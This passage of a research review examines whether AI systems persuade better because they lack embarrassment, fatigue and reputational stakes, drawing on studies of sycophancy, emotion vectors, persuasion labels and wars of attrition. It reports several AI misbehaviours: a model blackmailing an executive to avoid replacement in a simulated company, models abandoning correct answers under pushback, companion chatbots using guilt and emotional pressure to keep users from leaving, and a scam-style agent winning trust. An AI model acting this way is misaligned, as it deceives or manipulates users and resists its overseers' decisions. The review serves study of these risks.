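Larger models differ a lot from one another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without a line of pushback, to isolate that line's effect. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pushback by redoing the calculation in writing, and most of those replies were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. On moral questions, Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers at all.

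Huang and Zhang also tried insults, which moved the models less than polite disagreement did. Emotional appeals don't seem to help either. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), users got a model to adopt their answer 15.0% of the time by repeating it, and 13.2% of the time by adding emotion. If models yielded out of something like fear of losing face, insults and emotional pressure should work better than this. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also become less willing to yield when someone humiliates them, as Brown's participants did.

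The number of opponents does matter, however. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) placed a model in a discussion among four AI agents and had the others oppose it. Under unanimous opposition, less capable models conformed 91.5% of the time and more capable ones 41.5%. This resembles a person giving in at a meeting, but some of the conformity may be reasonable, because disagreement from several others is also evidence of a mistake.

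Premise 1, that an AI bears none of the social costs, may be true of embarrassment and still not give the AI much of an advantage. Fear of embarrassment mostly acts before a person speaks, by stopping them from making a weak argument or asking a naive question. Sycophancy acts later, when it makes an AI give in after the user objects. An AI may therefore be bolder than a person in the arguments it tries, but quicker to abandon them. For example, the chatbot in the kettle dispute could start with a very firm refusal and then give in when the user says "I don't think that's right".

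Most of these tests, though, asked models to answer questions, not to defend a side. A model instructed to persuade should be less likely to give in, and the one that consultants at BCG challenged tried harder to persuade them. But instructions don't always work. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, it still abandoned 7.3% of its right answers, barely fewer than the 7.9% it abandoned without the instruction. A firm that wants a chatbot to hold its position may have to choose its model carefully.

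A model can also concede in words without changing its answer. When allowed a full reply, OLMo-2 7B, another model that Lee tested, opened 80% of its replies to the objection with an apology or a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers on the same questions. Polite people do this too, and it may even help a persuader, because it lets the user save face while the persuader's argument stays the same.

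### Emotion-like states inside models

Whether a model has internal states that resemble embarrassment is a separate question from how it behaves. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, including "embarrassed", "humiliated" and "mortified", they had the model write stories about characters who felt that emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over those stories and subtracted the average for all emotions, which gave them a vector, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

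They then steered the model by adding or subtracting some of these vectors while it was writing. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "afraid" had mixed effects. In this model, yielding seems to have more to do with warmth than with fear. Repeating the test with the vector for embarrassment would give more direct evidence about the stakes argument.

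One result does look like social restraint. In a simulated company, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Turning down the "nervous" vector made it blackmail him more often and voice few moral reservations. This is the closest thing to evidence that an AI can hold back for reasons like a person's, though it comes from a single artificial scenario.

Two criticisms limit what we can conclude from the vectors. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that simple statistics about which words occur near each other reproduce most of the evidence that the model represents emotion concepts. This weakens the case that the vectors are more than a kind of dictionary, but it doesn't account for the effects of steering. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept that the vectors affect the model's output, but object that human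 emotions also narrow attention, speed up decisions and change motivation for a while, and that nobody has shown this in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, with no sign of a lasting mood, whereas an embarrassed person often stays cautious for the rest of the conversation.

Whether the model feels anything matters little to the stakes argument, as long as something makes it hold back. Training can apparently change how much it does. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained on different reactions differed in how often they stopped after being told they were wrong and, slightly, in how large a share they claimed in a negotiation.

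### The listener has less to lose too

People worry less about how they look when they think they are talking to a machine. The best-known evidence is *It's only a computer* (2014), in which Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had participants take a health interview with an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a person was controlling the interviewer and others that it was automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things, made less effort to give a good impression, and showed sadness more openly. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose.

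Later work supports this only in part. Soldiers who had returned from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of trauma to an animated interviewer than on an anonymous questionnaire (Lucas and colleagues, 2017). In a second, larger sample, the difference only approached statistical significance. A questionnaire is also a poor stand-in for a human interviewer, because it can't build rapport. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had students talk about their feelings with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person, and found that the students benefited equally from both.

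Studies of shopping give clearer results. In *Robots do not judge* (2023), Holthöwer and van Doorn report that customers felt less judged by a robot than by a human when buying something embarrassing, such as medication for a sexually transmitted disease, and preferred to be served by the robot. The advantage shrank when the robot looked very human. Jin, Walker and Reczek (2024) found a similar preference for chatbots that were clearly labelled as chatbots. Without the label, shoppers who worried about their image tended to assume they were dealing with a person.

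If people confide more in a machine, a persuader has more personal information to use. The customer with the kettle might never tell a human agent that money is tight this month, but might type it to a chatbot, which could then offer a small voucher at the right moment. It is uncertain how much such knowledge helps. Personal facts brought no clear benefit in the GPT-4 debates, but a confession may be more useful than someone's age or education. The customer may also be wrong to think that no person will see the conversation, since the shop can keep the transcript and have its staff read it.

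It is less clear whether people concede more easily to a machine. They might, because admitting a mistake to a person means losing face. But refusing a person is also awkward, and a customer can close a chat window without feeling rude. Having less face at stake could therefore make people easier to persuade, or it could make them more likely to end the conversation.

The evidence is similarly divided. Holthöwer and van Doorn found that once a situation had become embarrassing, a robot made customers less reluctant to accept what the service provider offered, which is a kind of concession. In the GPT-4 debates and in Tomaino's conversations, people changed their views more when they believed they were talking to an AI, but neither result shows that saving face was the reason. Ballot and colleagues found the opposite for conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

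The idea that people concede more easily to machines is therefore still mostly a supposition. The usual experiments test it poorly because participants give their final opinion in a private questionnaire and never have to admit to anyone that they changed their mind. A better test would ask half of them to tell their partner their final opinion directly. If saving face matters, people should report smaller changes of opinion to a human partner than in private, and this difference should be smaller when the partner is an AI.

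## Why people argue back less when the other side is a machine

Arguing takes effort and has little point if the other side will never change its mind. If people assume they can't persuade a machine, they may not bother to object to what it writes. An AI would then be more persuasive than a person making the same case, even if nobody was worried about losing face. Tomaino and Jung published evidence for this in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2026. However, other researchers who compared AI and human labels found either no advantage for the AI or an advantage for the human.

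### Counterarguing with a person and with an AI

Counterarguing means coming up with reasons against what the other side has just said. Someone who prefers to exercise in the morning might say that it gives them energy for the day. When their partner answers that evening exercise relieves stress and improves sleep, they reply that it's easier to get motivated in the morning. They now have a second reason for their own view, and will need a third if the partner answers that too.

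Participants in Tomaino's experiments talked with a language model that argued for the opposite of their initial view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Those who thought it was an AI disagreed openly less often. They used fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. They also moved further towards the partner's view. Tomaino's summary of the experiments doesn't give the size of these differences, so it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

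His explanation rests on perceived persuadability, meaning how far a person believes the other side could be made to change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many said that an AI couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people get some satisfaction from changing another person's mind, so they argue when they see a chance of doing it. In symbols, a person argues back when

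p × v > c

where p is the chance they think they have of changing the other side's mind, v is what they would get out of it, and c is the effort and awkwardness of arguing. Suppose v is 10 and c is 2. Someone who thinks they have a 40% chance with a human partner will argue, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 2. If they give themselves a 10% chance with an AI, they will let the point go. They then rehearse fewer reasons for their own view, which makes them easier to move.

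Three variations on the experiment fit this account. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, which raises p, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner, which raises v. The AI lost its advantage over a human source when participants read a single message they couldn't answer, which makes p zero whoever wrote it.

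The variations also count against two simpler explanations. The first is that people raised fewer objections simply because they found the arguments convincing. However, persuasion fell when the researchers changed only participants' goals or their beliefs about the AI. The second is that people trust an AI more because they think it knows more. That should also have given the AI an advantage in one-way messages, but it had none there.

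The weakest step in this argument is the last one, that people who argue back less are persuaded more. Arguing back strengthens a view by making people think of reasons for it, but it also shows the persuader which reasons to attack. In a discussion about when to exercise, for example, someone who says that motivation matters most will get a reply about motivation. No reply can settle that question, so thinking of reasons probably strengthens the person's view more than revealing them weakens it. A belief based on a factual mistake is easier to change this way, because a single correction may remove the main reason for holding it.

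### When the label made no difference

Boissin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue over two rounds of conversation against either a conspiracy theory (506 people) or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim (449 people). On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' confidence fell by about 10 points for the conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Labeling GPT-4o as an "AI" or an "expert" made no significant difference.

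A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured a model without the label by about 518,000 to 1. This overstates the evidence against an effect of the label, because the losing model had six extra terms, covering the label, the AI's tone of voice, and every combination of label, tone and type of belief. If all six contributed equally, the evidence against each would be the sixth root of 518,000, or about 9 to 1, which is still fairly good evidence.

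Some participants may not have believed the label. At the end of the study, 45% of those in the expert group described their partner in terms that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

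The participants' language is the evidence that bears most directly on Tomaino's experiments. People who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but their use of argument connectives, the words that link one claim to another, did not differ significantly. So there is no sign that they argued less with the AI. This is compatible with Tomaino's explanation, which predicts equal persuasion where people argue equally hard, but it leaves open why they argued equally hard here and not about exercise.

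In debunking conversations, the content of the replies seems to matter far more than the partner's identity. For *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 584 people whose belief had weakened what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. People don't always know what persuaded them, but the experiment's results support their answers. The AI still weakened beliefs when the researchers asked participants to debate it or told them that it aimed to change their minds. It failed only when they instructed it to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

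The debate condition resembles the one in which Tomaino gave people the goal of persuading the AI. In Tomaino's study, arguing back removed much of the AI's advantage over a supposed human, but in the debunking study it wasn't enough to protect the belief. The results are compatible because the first concerns the difference between the AI and human labels, while the second concerns the whole effect of the conversation. Together they suggest that counterarguing is a weak defence against someone with good evidence.

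### Less bias and less intent to persuade

The research by Tormala and Lu suggests a different reason why people might resist a machine less. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, report four experiments with about 2,100 people, who each read a message that went against their own view on a political issue. Within each experiment, only the stated source varied. In the first two experiments, the message concerned universal healthcare and came either from ChatGPT or from a human. The human was another participant in one experiment (457 people) and an expert on the topic in the other (449 people). Readers rated the source on three qualities:

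| Quality | ChatGPT, first experiment | Another participant | ChatGPT, second experiment | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Trying to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

ChatGPT came out ahead on all three, even against the expert. Readers apparently gave the expert credit for knowing more than an ordinary participant, but also suspected the expert of more bias and a stronger wish to persuade. (The two groups of readers were separate, but they rated ChatGPT almost identically, so the comparison is reasonable.)

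The other two experiments measured the effects of these impressions. People were more receptive to a message about vaccination when they thought it came from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, than from a social media influencer. They were also more willing to share the message and look for more information. In the last experiment, the message was about gun control, and readers were told it came from either an advocacy group or PaLM 2, another Google model. Those who were told it came from PaLM 2 were more receptive and felt warmer towards people on the other side of the issue (40.5 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer).

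Many people expect influencers and advocacy groups to have an agenda, so comparing AI with them is an easier test than comparing it with a family doctor would have been. Being receptive to a message is also different from being persuaded by it, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary.

In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), Tormala explains the result by saying that people assume a person on the other side is uninformed, biased and only trying to win, and so dismiss them. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, an earlier paper in *Psychological Science*, had already proposed a related idea, that people see artificial agents as having no goals or intentions of their own.

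The belief that a machine has no opinions could also explain Tomaino's results, because people would have no reason to suspect it of pushing a view or to try to change its mind. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about one-way messages. If people resist an AI less because they think it is neutral, it should have an advantage in those messages too, as Lu and colleagues found. If they resist it less because arguing seems pointless, the advantage should disappear when they can't reply, as Tomaino found.

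### Reconciling the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The comparison should also include the experiments by Ballot and colleagues, in which the human label did better.

| Experiments | Human label | Topic | Chance to reply | Label that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | another participant | matters of opinion | yes | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | expert | conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | two rounds | neither |
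| Ballot and colleagues | student, journalist or trainee social worker | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | three rounds | human |
| Lu and colleagues | influencer or advocacy group | vaccination, gun control | no | AI (for receptiveness) |

Boissin and colleagues may have found no difference because their human label was an expert. Few people expect to talk an expert out of a professional opinion, so an expert may seem almost as hard to persuade as a machine. The human in Tomaino's experiments was another participant, who seems easier to persuade. If so, people in the debunking study saw little chance of changing the other side's mind under either label, while those in Tomaino's experiments saw little chance only with the AI.

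Two results count against this as a full explanation. Ballot and colleagues used human labels that didn't suggest expertise on the topic, yet the AI did worse rather than better. Readers in the healthcare experiments also thought an expert was more biased than ChatGPT and more intent on persuading them, so the AI should have had some advantage over the expert in the debunking study too. The two effects might have cancelled out in that study, but that would be a coincidence.

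The chance to reply explains the contrast within Tomaino's experiments. It also fits the study by Gallegos and colleagues, in which labels didn't change how much a one-way policy message persuaded people. But it doesn't explain why the AI label didn't make longer conversations about COVID-19 more persuasive. On a questionnaire, participants in that study reported about as much silent counterarguing under both labels, with slightly more under the AI label (p = 0.06). Tomaino counted objections that people typed, but someone who sees no point in replying to a chatbot may still object silently to what it writes.

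Other studies suggest that the conversational format itself adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interacting with an AI changed people's attitudes much more than a single generic message did. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people discussed controversial policies in Hebrew, and AI and human partners changed their opinions by similar amounts, both in written text and in live Telegram chats. But the AI and human partners may have differed in the quality of their arguments, which could have hidden an effect of what people believed about them.

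Tomaino's explanation fits the GPT-4 debates less well. Everyone had to argue for an assigned side, which ought to remove the AI's advantage. Yet people who believed they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, while their guesses about human opponents were no better than chance. But if they recognised GPT-4 by its good arguments, their belief that it was an AI didn't cause the shift.

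Topic seems the best explanation for most of the remaining disagreement. Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants rated their partner 0.68 points less neutral, on a seven-point scale, when they thought it was an AI. Each extra point of perceived neutrality was associated with a 5.65-point larger fall in belief. Multiplying the two gives about 3.8 points, roughly two-thirds of the human label's 5.9-point advantage.

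That calculation assumes that neutrality affected belief. Participants gave the ratings afterwards, so some may have called the partner biased because it had failed to convince them. The researchers also removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left a more trusting group under the human label. Still, the finding that an AI can seem less neutral than a person counts against the idea that machines seem impartial everywhere. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) describes her own work, in which AI-written corrections of false claims were also more effective when labelled as coming from a human expert.

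The date of each study may also matter. Google retired the name Bard in early 2024, so the vaccination experiment probably took place when people were still fairly unsuspicious of chatbots. Ballot and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, and they suspect that bad experiences and bad press had made people warier by then. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* showed that what people hear about a model can matter, since messages about its political slant made it less persuasive.

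None of these experiments varied the topic, the human label and the chance to reply all at once, so this reconciliation is partly guesswork. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that her null result means only that source effects weren't a limiting factor in her setting, not that they never matter.

### What this means for premise 4

Premise 4 of the stakes argument is that a person talking to an AI still bears the social costs of the exchange and doesn't correct for the difference in stakes. Tomaino's results support the conclusion that people are at a disadvantage, but for another reason. His participants held back because they saw little to gain from arguing. The cost of arguing, c, may even have been lower with the AI, because a clumsy objection is less embarrassing in front of a machine. A lower c alone would have made them argue more, so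 the fall in p must have outweighed it.

Many models drop correct answers under pressure, so the belief that an AI can't change its mind is also largely false. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) describes experiments by Bozdag and colleagues in which models changed how much they agreed with a claim when someone argued with them, and changed more as the conversation went on. People who give up after one attempt may therefore stop just before arguing starts to work.

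The belief is partly right, however. Persuading a chatbot usually changes only that conversation, and the next customer gets the same refusal. This makes winning less satisfying for people who argue because they enjoy changing minds, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a refund.

The customer with the kettle has £60 to gain, so v is large and they should argue with a chatbot about as hard as with a human agent. They will stop early only if they think the refusal is hard-coded. If the shop has allowed its chatbot to make exceptions, that mistake costs them £60. The shop could encourage the mistake by having the chatbot call every decision final.

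A human agent can do much the same by saying that the system won't allow a refund. Anyone who seems unable to budge has this advantage, and an AI that passes for a person may lose it. This complicates rules that require chatbots to identify themselves, since disclosure may preserve the advantage. It may also fade as more people learn how easily they can get chatbots to change their answers. In Tomaino's experiments, it shrank when participants heard that the AI could change its decision.

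## Fatigue and persistence

People also give up arguments because they are tired, as the customer with the kettle might at one in the morning. The claim that an AI never gets tired can mean three different things, some of which help a persuader more than others.

### Stamina, trying again and capacity

Stamina is the ability to keep going within one conversation. Willingness to try again is the readiness to start another conversation after one has failed, as when a salesperson who heard "no" on Monday decides whether to call again on Thursday. Capacity is how many conversations a persuader can hold at once. A call-centre agent might have plenty of stamina but hate calling people back and cope with only three chats at a time.

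Throughput is separate from fatigue and persistence. The AI that researchers slowed to the pace of human debaters could still have argued all night without tiring, and a person who types fast can still tire within a few hours.

Language models don't tire, but they don't try again unless someone sets them up to. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent built to chat with people over several days. The underlying model only responded to messages, so the researchers had to add software that detected long silences and used another model to judge whether the person seemed open to hearing more. Whoever runs an AI therefore decides whether it tries again, just as a firm can decide this for its human staff.

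Greater capacity lets a persuader reach more people, but it makes each conversation more persuasive only when the human competitor is overloaded. In the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues investigated, each worker runs dozens of chats at once, so each victim gets only a fraction of the worker's attention.

### The war of attrition

Game theorists model contests of stamina as a war of attrition. Two sides want the same prize, each loses something every round it stays in, and the last to quit wins. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988) traces the game to John Maynard Smith, who introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Economists later applied it to price wars.

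Suppose the refund is worth £60 to both the customer and the shop, and each round of the chat costs the customer £2 in time and irritation. If the customer is sure that the chatbot will never give way, their best reply is to quit at once, because staying for n rounds would lose them £2n and win nothing. If the customer is going to quit at once, the shop loses nothing by having the chatbot refuse forever. Neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone, so the two plans form an equilibrium.

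The game has other equilibria. If each round costs the shop even a penny, and the shop is sure that this customer will never quit, its best reply is to pay the refund immediately. So the shop's lower costs aren't enough for it to win unless the customer also believes that the shop will outlast them.

In a third equilibrium, each side holds out for a random length of time. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) derives it from the condition that each side must be indifferent between staying and leaving. The customer is indifferent when the shop's chance of giving way in the next round, multiplied by £60, equals the £2 that the round costs the customer. The shop must therefore have a 2/60, or about 3%, chance of giving way each round. A round costs the shop £0.01, so by the same reasoning the customer must have a 0.01/60, or 1 in 6,000, chance of quitting each round. The customer then wins more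 than 99% of the time, although their costs are 200 times higher.

This makes mathematical sense but seems unrealistic. Levin finds a similar result odd in his own example, where the player who values the prize half as much wins two times out of three. A small change to the game removes the oddity. Suppose each side has some chance of being a type that never quits, whatever the cost. The game then has only one equilibrium, in which the weaker side often quits at the very start. When the customer is the weaker side, the chance of this is

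Q = 1 − z₁ × z₂^(−r)

where z₁ is the chance that the customer never quits, z₂ is the chance that the shop never quits, and r is the shop's cost per round divided by the customer's (when the prize is worth the same to both). If both chances are 1% and r is 0.01/2 = 0.005, Q is 99%. Nearly every customer gives up without a fight. If a human agent found each round as unpleasant as the customer does, r would be 1 and Q would be zero.

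The reason is that each side is trying to work out whether the other will ever quit. With these numbers, a shop that has refused for about 140 rounds has convinced the customer that it will never quit. The customer would need more than 27,000 rounds to convince the shop.

In Myatt's (2005) version, the side that looks weaker beforehand almost always quits instantly, even if it actually values the prize more. A chatbot could therefore win because people assume it is tireless, before its stamina has made any difference. This resembles Tomaino's finding that people argue less with a machine because they think they can't change its mind.

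### When the person can close the window

The refund dispute fits the model because the shop already has the money, so a customer who closes the chat has conceded. But the model still leaves out a lot, including that the customer could phone the next day, dispute the payment with their bank or write an angry review.

The model fits persuasion much less well. Someone who closes the window on a chatbot arguing for a city centre without cars keeps their opinion, so the chatbot has failed. Stamina therefore helps a party that is refusing something, such as the shop, much more than one that is asking for something.

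A persuader who needs people to stay has a reason to make leaving harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond when users say goodbye. Users do so in only about 12 to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times for each of six apps.

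In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never used emotional pressure, so the pressure is a matter of design and a companion chatbot can work without it.

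De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 Americans who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After a neutral goodbye, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing first, they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. In a second experiment, the effect was as strong after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a bond built up over time.

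Of the people who kept writing after one of the manipulative replies, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, so staying another 80 seconds doesn't mean they had changed their minds. Still, 43% replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. They knew it was an AI but tried not to be rude, which is some of the best evidence for the part of premise 4 that says people have social stakes even when they talk to a machine. The experiment had no human partner, so it can't show whether a clingy person would have kept them longer.

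### Asking again

Most people who refuse a request once can be asked again. If a request has a 5% chance of success and someone makes it 20 times, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

This looks like a strong argument for an AI that never gets discouraged. But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that a refusal tells us nothing about the next attempt and does nothing to it. The result changes a lot under other assumptions:

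| What a refusal does or reveals | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| 10% of people who refuse block the sender | 33% |
| Annoyance cuts the next attempt's chance by a fifth | 22% |
| 5% of people always agree, and the rest never do | 5% |

The last row matters most for persuasion. A 5% success rate may mean that everyone is slightly persuadable, or that a few people are easy to persuade and the rest cannot be persuaded. In the second case, asking 20 different people once each works better than asking one person 20 times, and it depends more on the capacity to reach many people than on willingness to try again. People also learn, so someone who has heard the same pitch three times recognises the fourth from its opening words.

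The best field evidence comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Chinese online lender's records of calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. The lender's AI callers were scripted and had obviously synthetic voices, and most of the cases date from 2021 and 2022, so the study provides little evidence about how well a current language model would argue, but more about persistence.

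The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI permanently, and passed larger ones to people by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above this limit. After a month, the AI had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers had. It kept calling almost twice a day for the rest of the year, while the human callers reduced their calls, and the gap narrowed to about 5 points. The AI's persistence may have helped, but the human callers also had less left to collect, because most borrowers who were going to pay them already had.

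Human callers were also persistent. During the first 25 days, they called two to four times as often as the AI. In the early days, any borrower who had neither paid nor promised to pay got a different caller each day, and callers could choose among several phone numbers so that borrowers couldn't easily block them. An individual caller may get tired or discouraged, but a firm can replace them with a colleague. This weakens premise 2 of the stakes argument, that social consequences make human speakers hold back, when those speakers work in a team.

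The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. People called half of the borrowers from the start, while the AI called the other half until the fifth day, when people took over. By day 5, the AI was 12 points behind. The gap fell to 0.8 points by day 30 but hardly closed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the following 12 months. The AI's early calls therefore seem to have made later requests less likely to succeed, even when a person made them.

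### Contact over days and weeks

Repeated contact might work better when people don't mind it. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the Talk2AI study, which followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations. Each person discussed one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with one of four language models, keeping the same topic and model throughout. After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

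People's conviction barely changed from week to week, and most who were firmly convinced after the first conversation were still firmly convinced after the fourth. Their answers about whether they had changed their opinion varied more, and people who trusted language models reported more change. Evidently, people can feel influenced by an argument without giving up their position.

This suggests that four conversations don't have four times the effect of one, but the study is a weak test of persuasion. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the comparison excludes any change during that conversation. The study had no comparison group that talked with a human persuader, and none that had no conversations. The software also encouraged participants to question the AI, with ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" Only 814 of the 2,545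 people invited completed all four weeks, and those who found the AI tedious had probably left.

Gressel and colleagues compared an AI with people in a study of romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were both human. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Both had similar invented life stories and a daily agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

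On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 people (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also trusted the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. One volunteer called it a very good listener that was interested in everything they had to say.

The AI won even though the researchers had delayed its replies by several minutes and kept it offline overnight unless the volunteer wrote first. Its advantage may have come from being able to keep showing interest in a stranger's day. People find that tiring by the seventh time, and it shows in what they write. However, the experiment didn't measure this, and a model might simply be better at sounding interested from the first message.

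The result is also fragile. The difference in compliance rests on six people, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful. Volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment can't show whether the AI would have held their attention without that agreement. Real scammers also have months of practice, which the university staff lacked.

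Over a month, people may start to treat an AI more like a companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that participants' odds of saying goodbye to the AI were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. Someone who feels obliged to say goodbye also gives the AI a chance to object to their leaving. How strongly the AI sought a relationship affected participants' goodbyes only in the month-long study, so brief experiments may underestimate an AI companion's influence on regular users.

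### Models in long conversations

Models get worse as conversations go on, although Premise 1 treats an AI as free of fatigue. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) summarises the best-known measurement, in which researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The models did 39% worse on average when the user's requirements arrived over several turns than when they arrived all at once.

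Newer models still have the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on questions that required them to combine several facts. When the parts of a question came one at a time, the models' average accuracy score fell 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190. The tasks differed from those in the earlier measurement, so this result isn't evidence of progress. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also got worse, and those that did best with complete instructions weren't necessarily the most robust.

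The losses can be large in medical conversations. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models the possible answers to clinical questions one at a time instead of all at once. Performance fell by up to 30% on average, and by 65% for some models. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions that real patients had asked one after another. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second, although follow-up questions may also be harder.

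A drop in performance by the second question comes too early to resemble exhaustion. One cause is that models get confused by their own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting those replies from the conversation restored part of the lost performance in mathematics. Another is that models don't keep track of what the user has withdrawn. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that even frontier models treat outdated parts of a conversation as current. If a customer stops asking for a refund and offers to accept a repair, a chatbot may keep refusing the refund.

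Losing its role could be worse for a persuader than losing track of details. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models given a character to play drifted back towards their default personality over long dialogues. That default is usually helpful and accommodating, so a chatbot told to negotiate hard might soften by the fiftieth message. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied the opposite drift, away from the default assistant, and found it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while conversations about coding stayed stable.

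All of this makes a very long conversation riskier for an AI persuader. But a model starts its next conversation fresh, which gives it an advantage over a person who is on their fortieth call of the day and tired from the first 39. Developers can also reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to do 92 to 100% as well over several turns as they did in one. And mistakes don't always do a persuader much harm. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment once forgot a volunteer's name and once introduced itself again, but it recovered with excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today".

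An AI's persistence also costs money. The model processes the whole conversation each time it replies, so later replies usually require more computing than early ones. The principal pays for this, and can limit the number of messages or have the chatbot offer a voucher when a dispute drags on. For a shop, a few more replies will usually cost far less than a £60 refund, but the comparison can differ in other settings. Choi and colleagues found the AI less cost-effective than human callers, even after subtracting the callers' salaries, except on small debts, where it matched them. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to fully automating romance scams, because the forced labour of trafficking victims was still cheaper than paying for a model.

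## Reputation and the cost of false claims

Embarrassment and fatigue limit how hard people argue, while reputation mainly limits what they are willing to claim. A person who lies to win one argument can lose many later ones because listeners stop trusting them. An AI system has no personal stake in later arguments, so it might lie more freely than a person would. But listeners who realize this may believe it less.

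### How reputation keeps speakers honest

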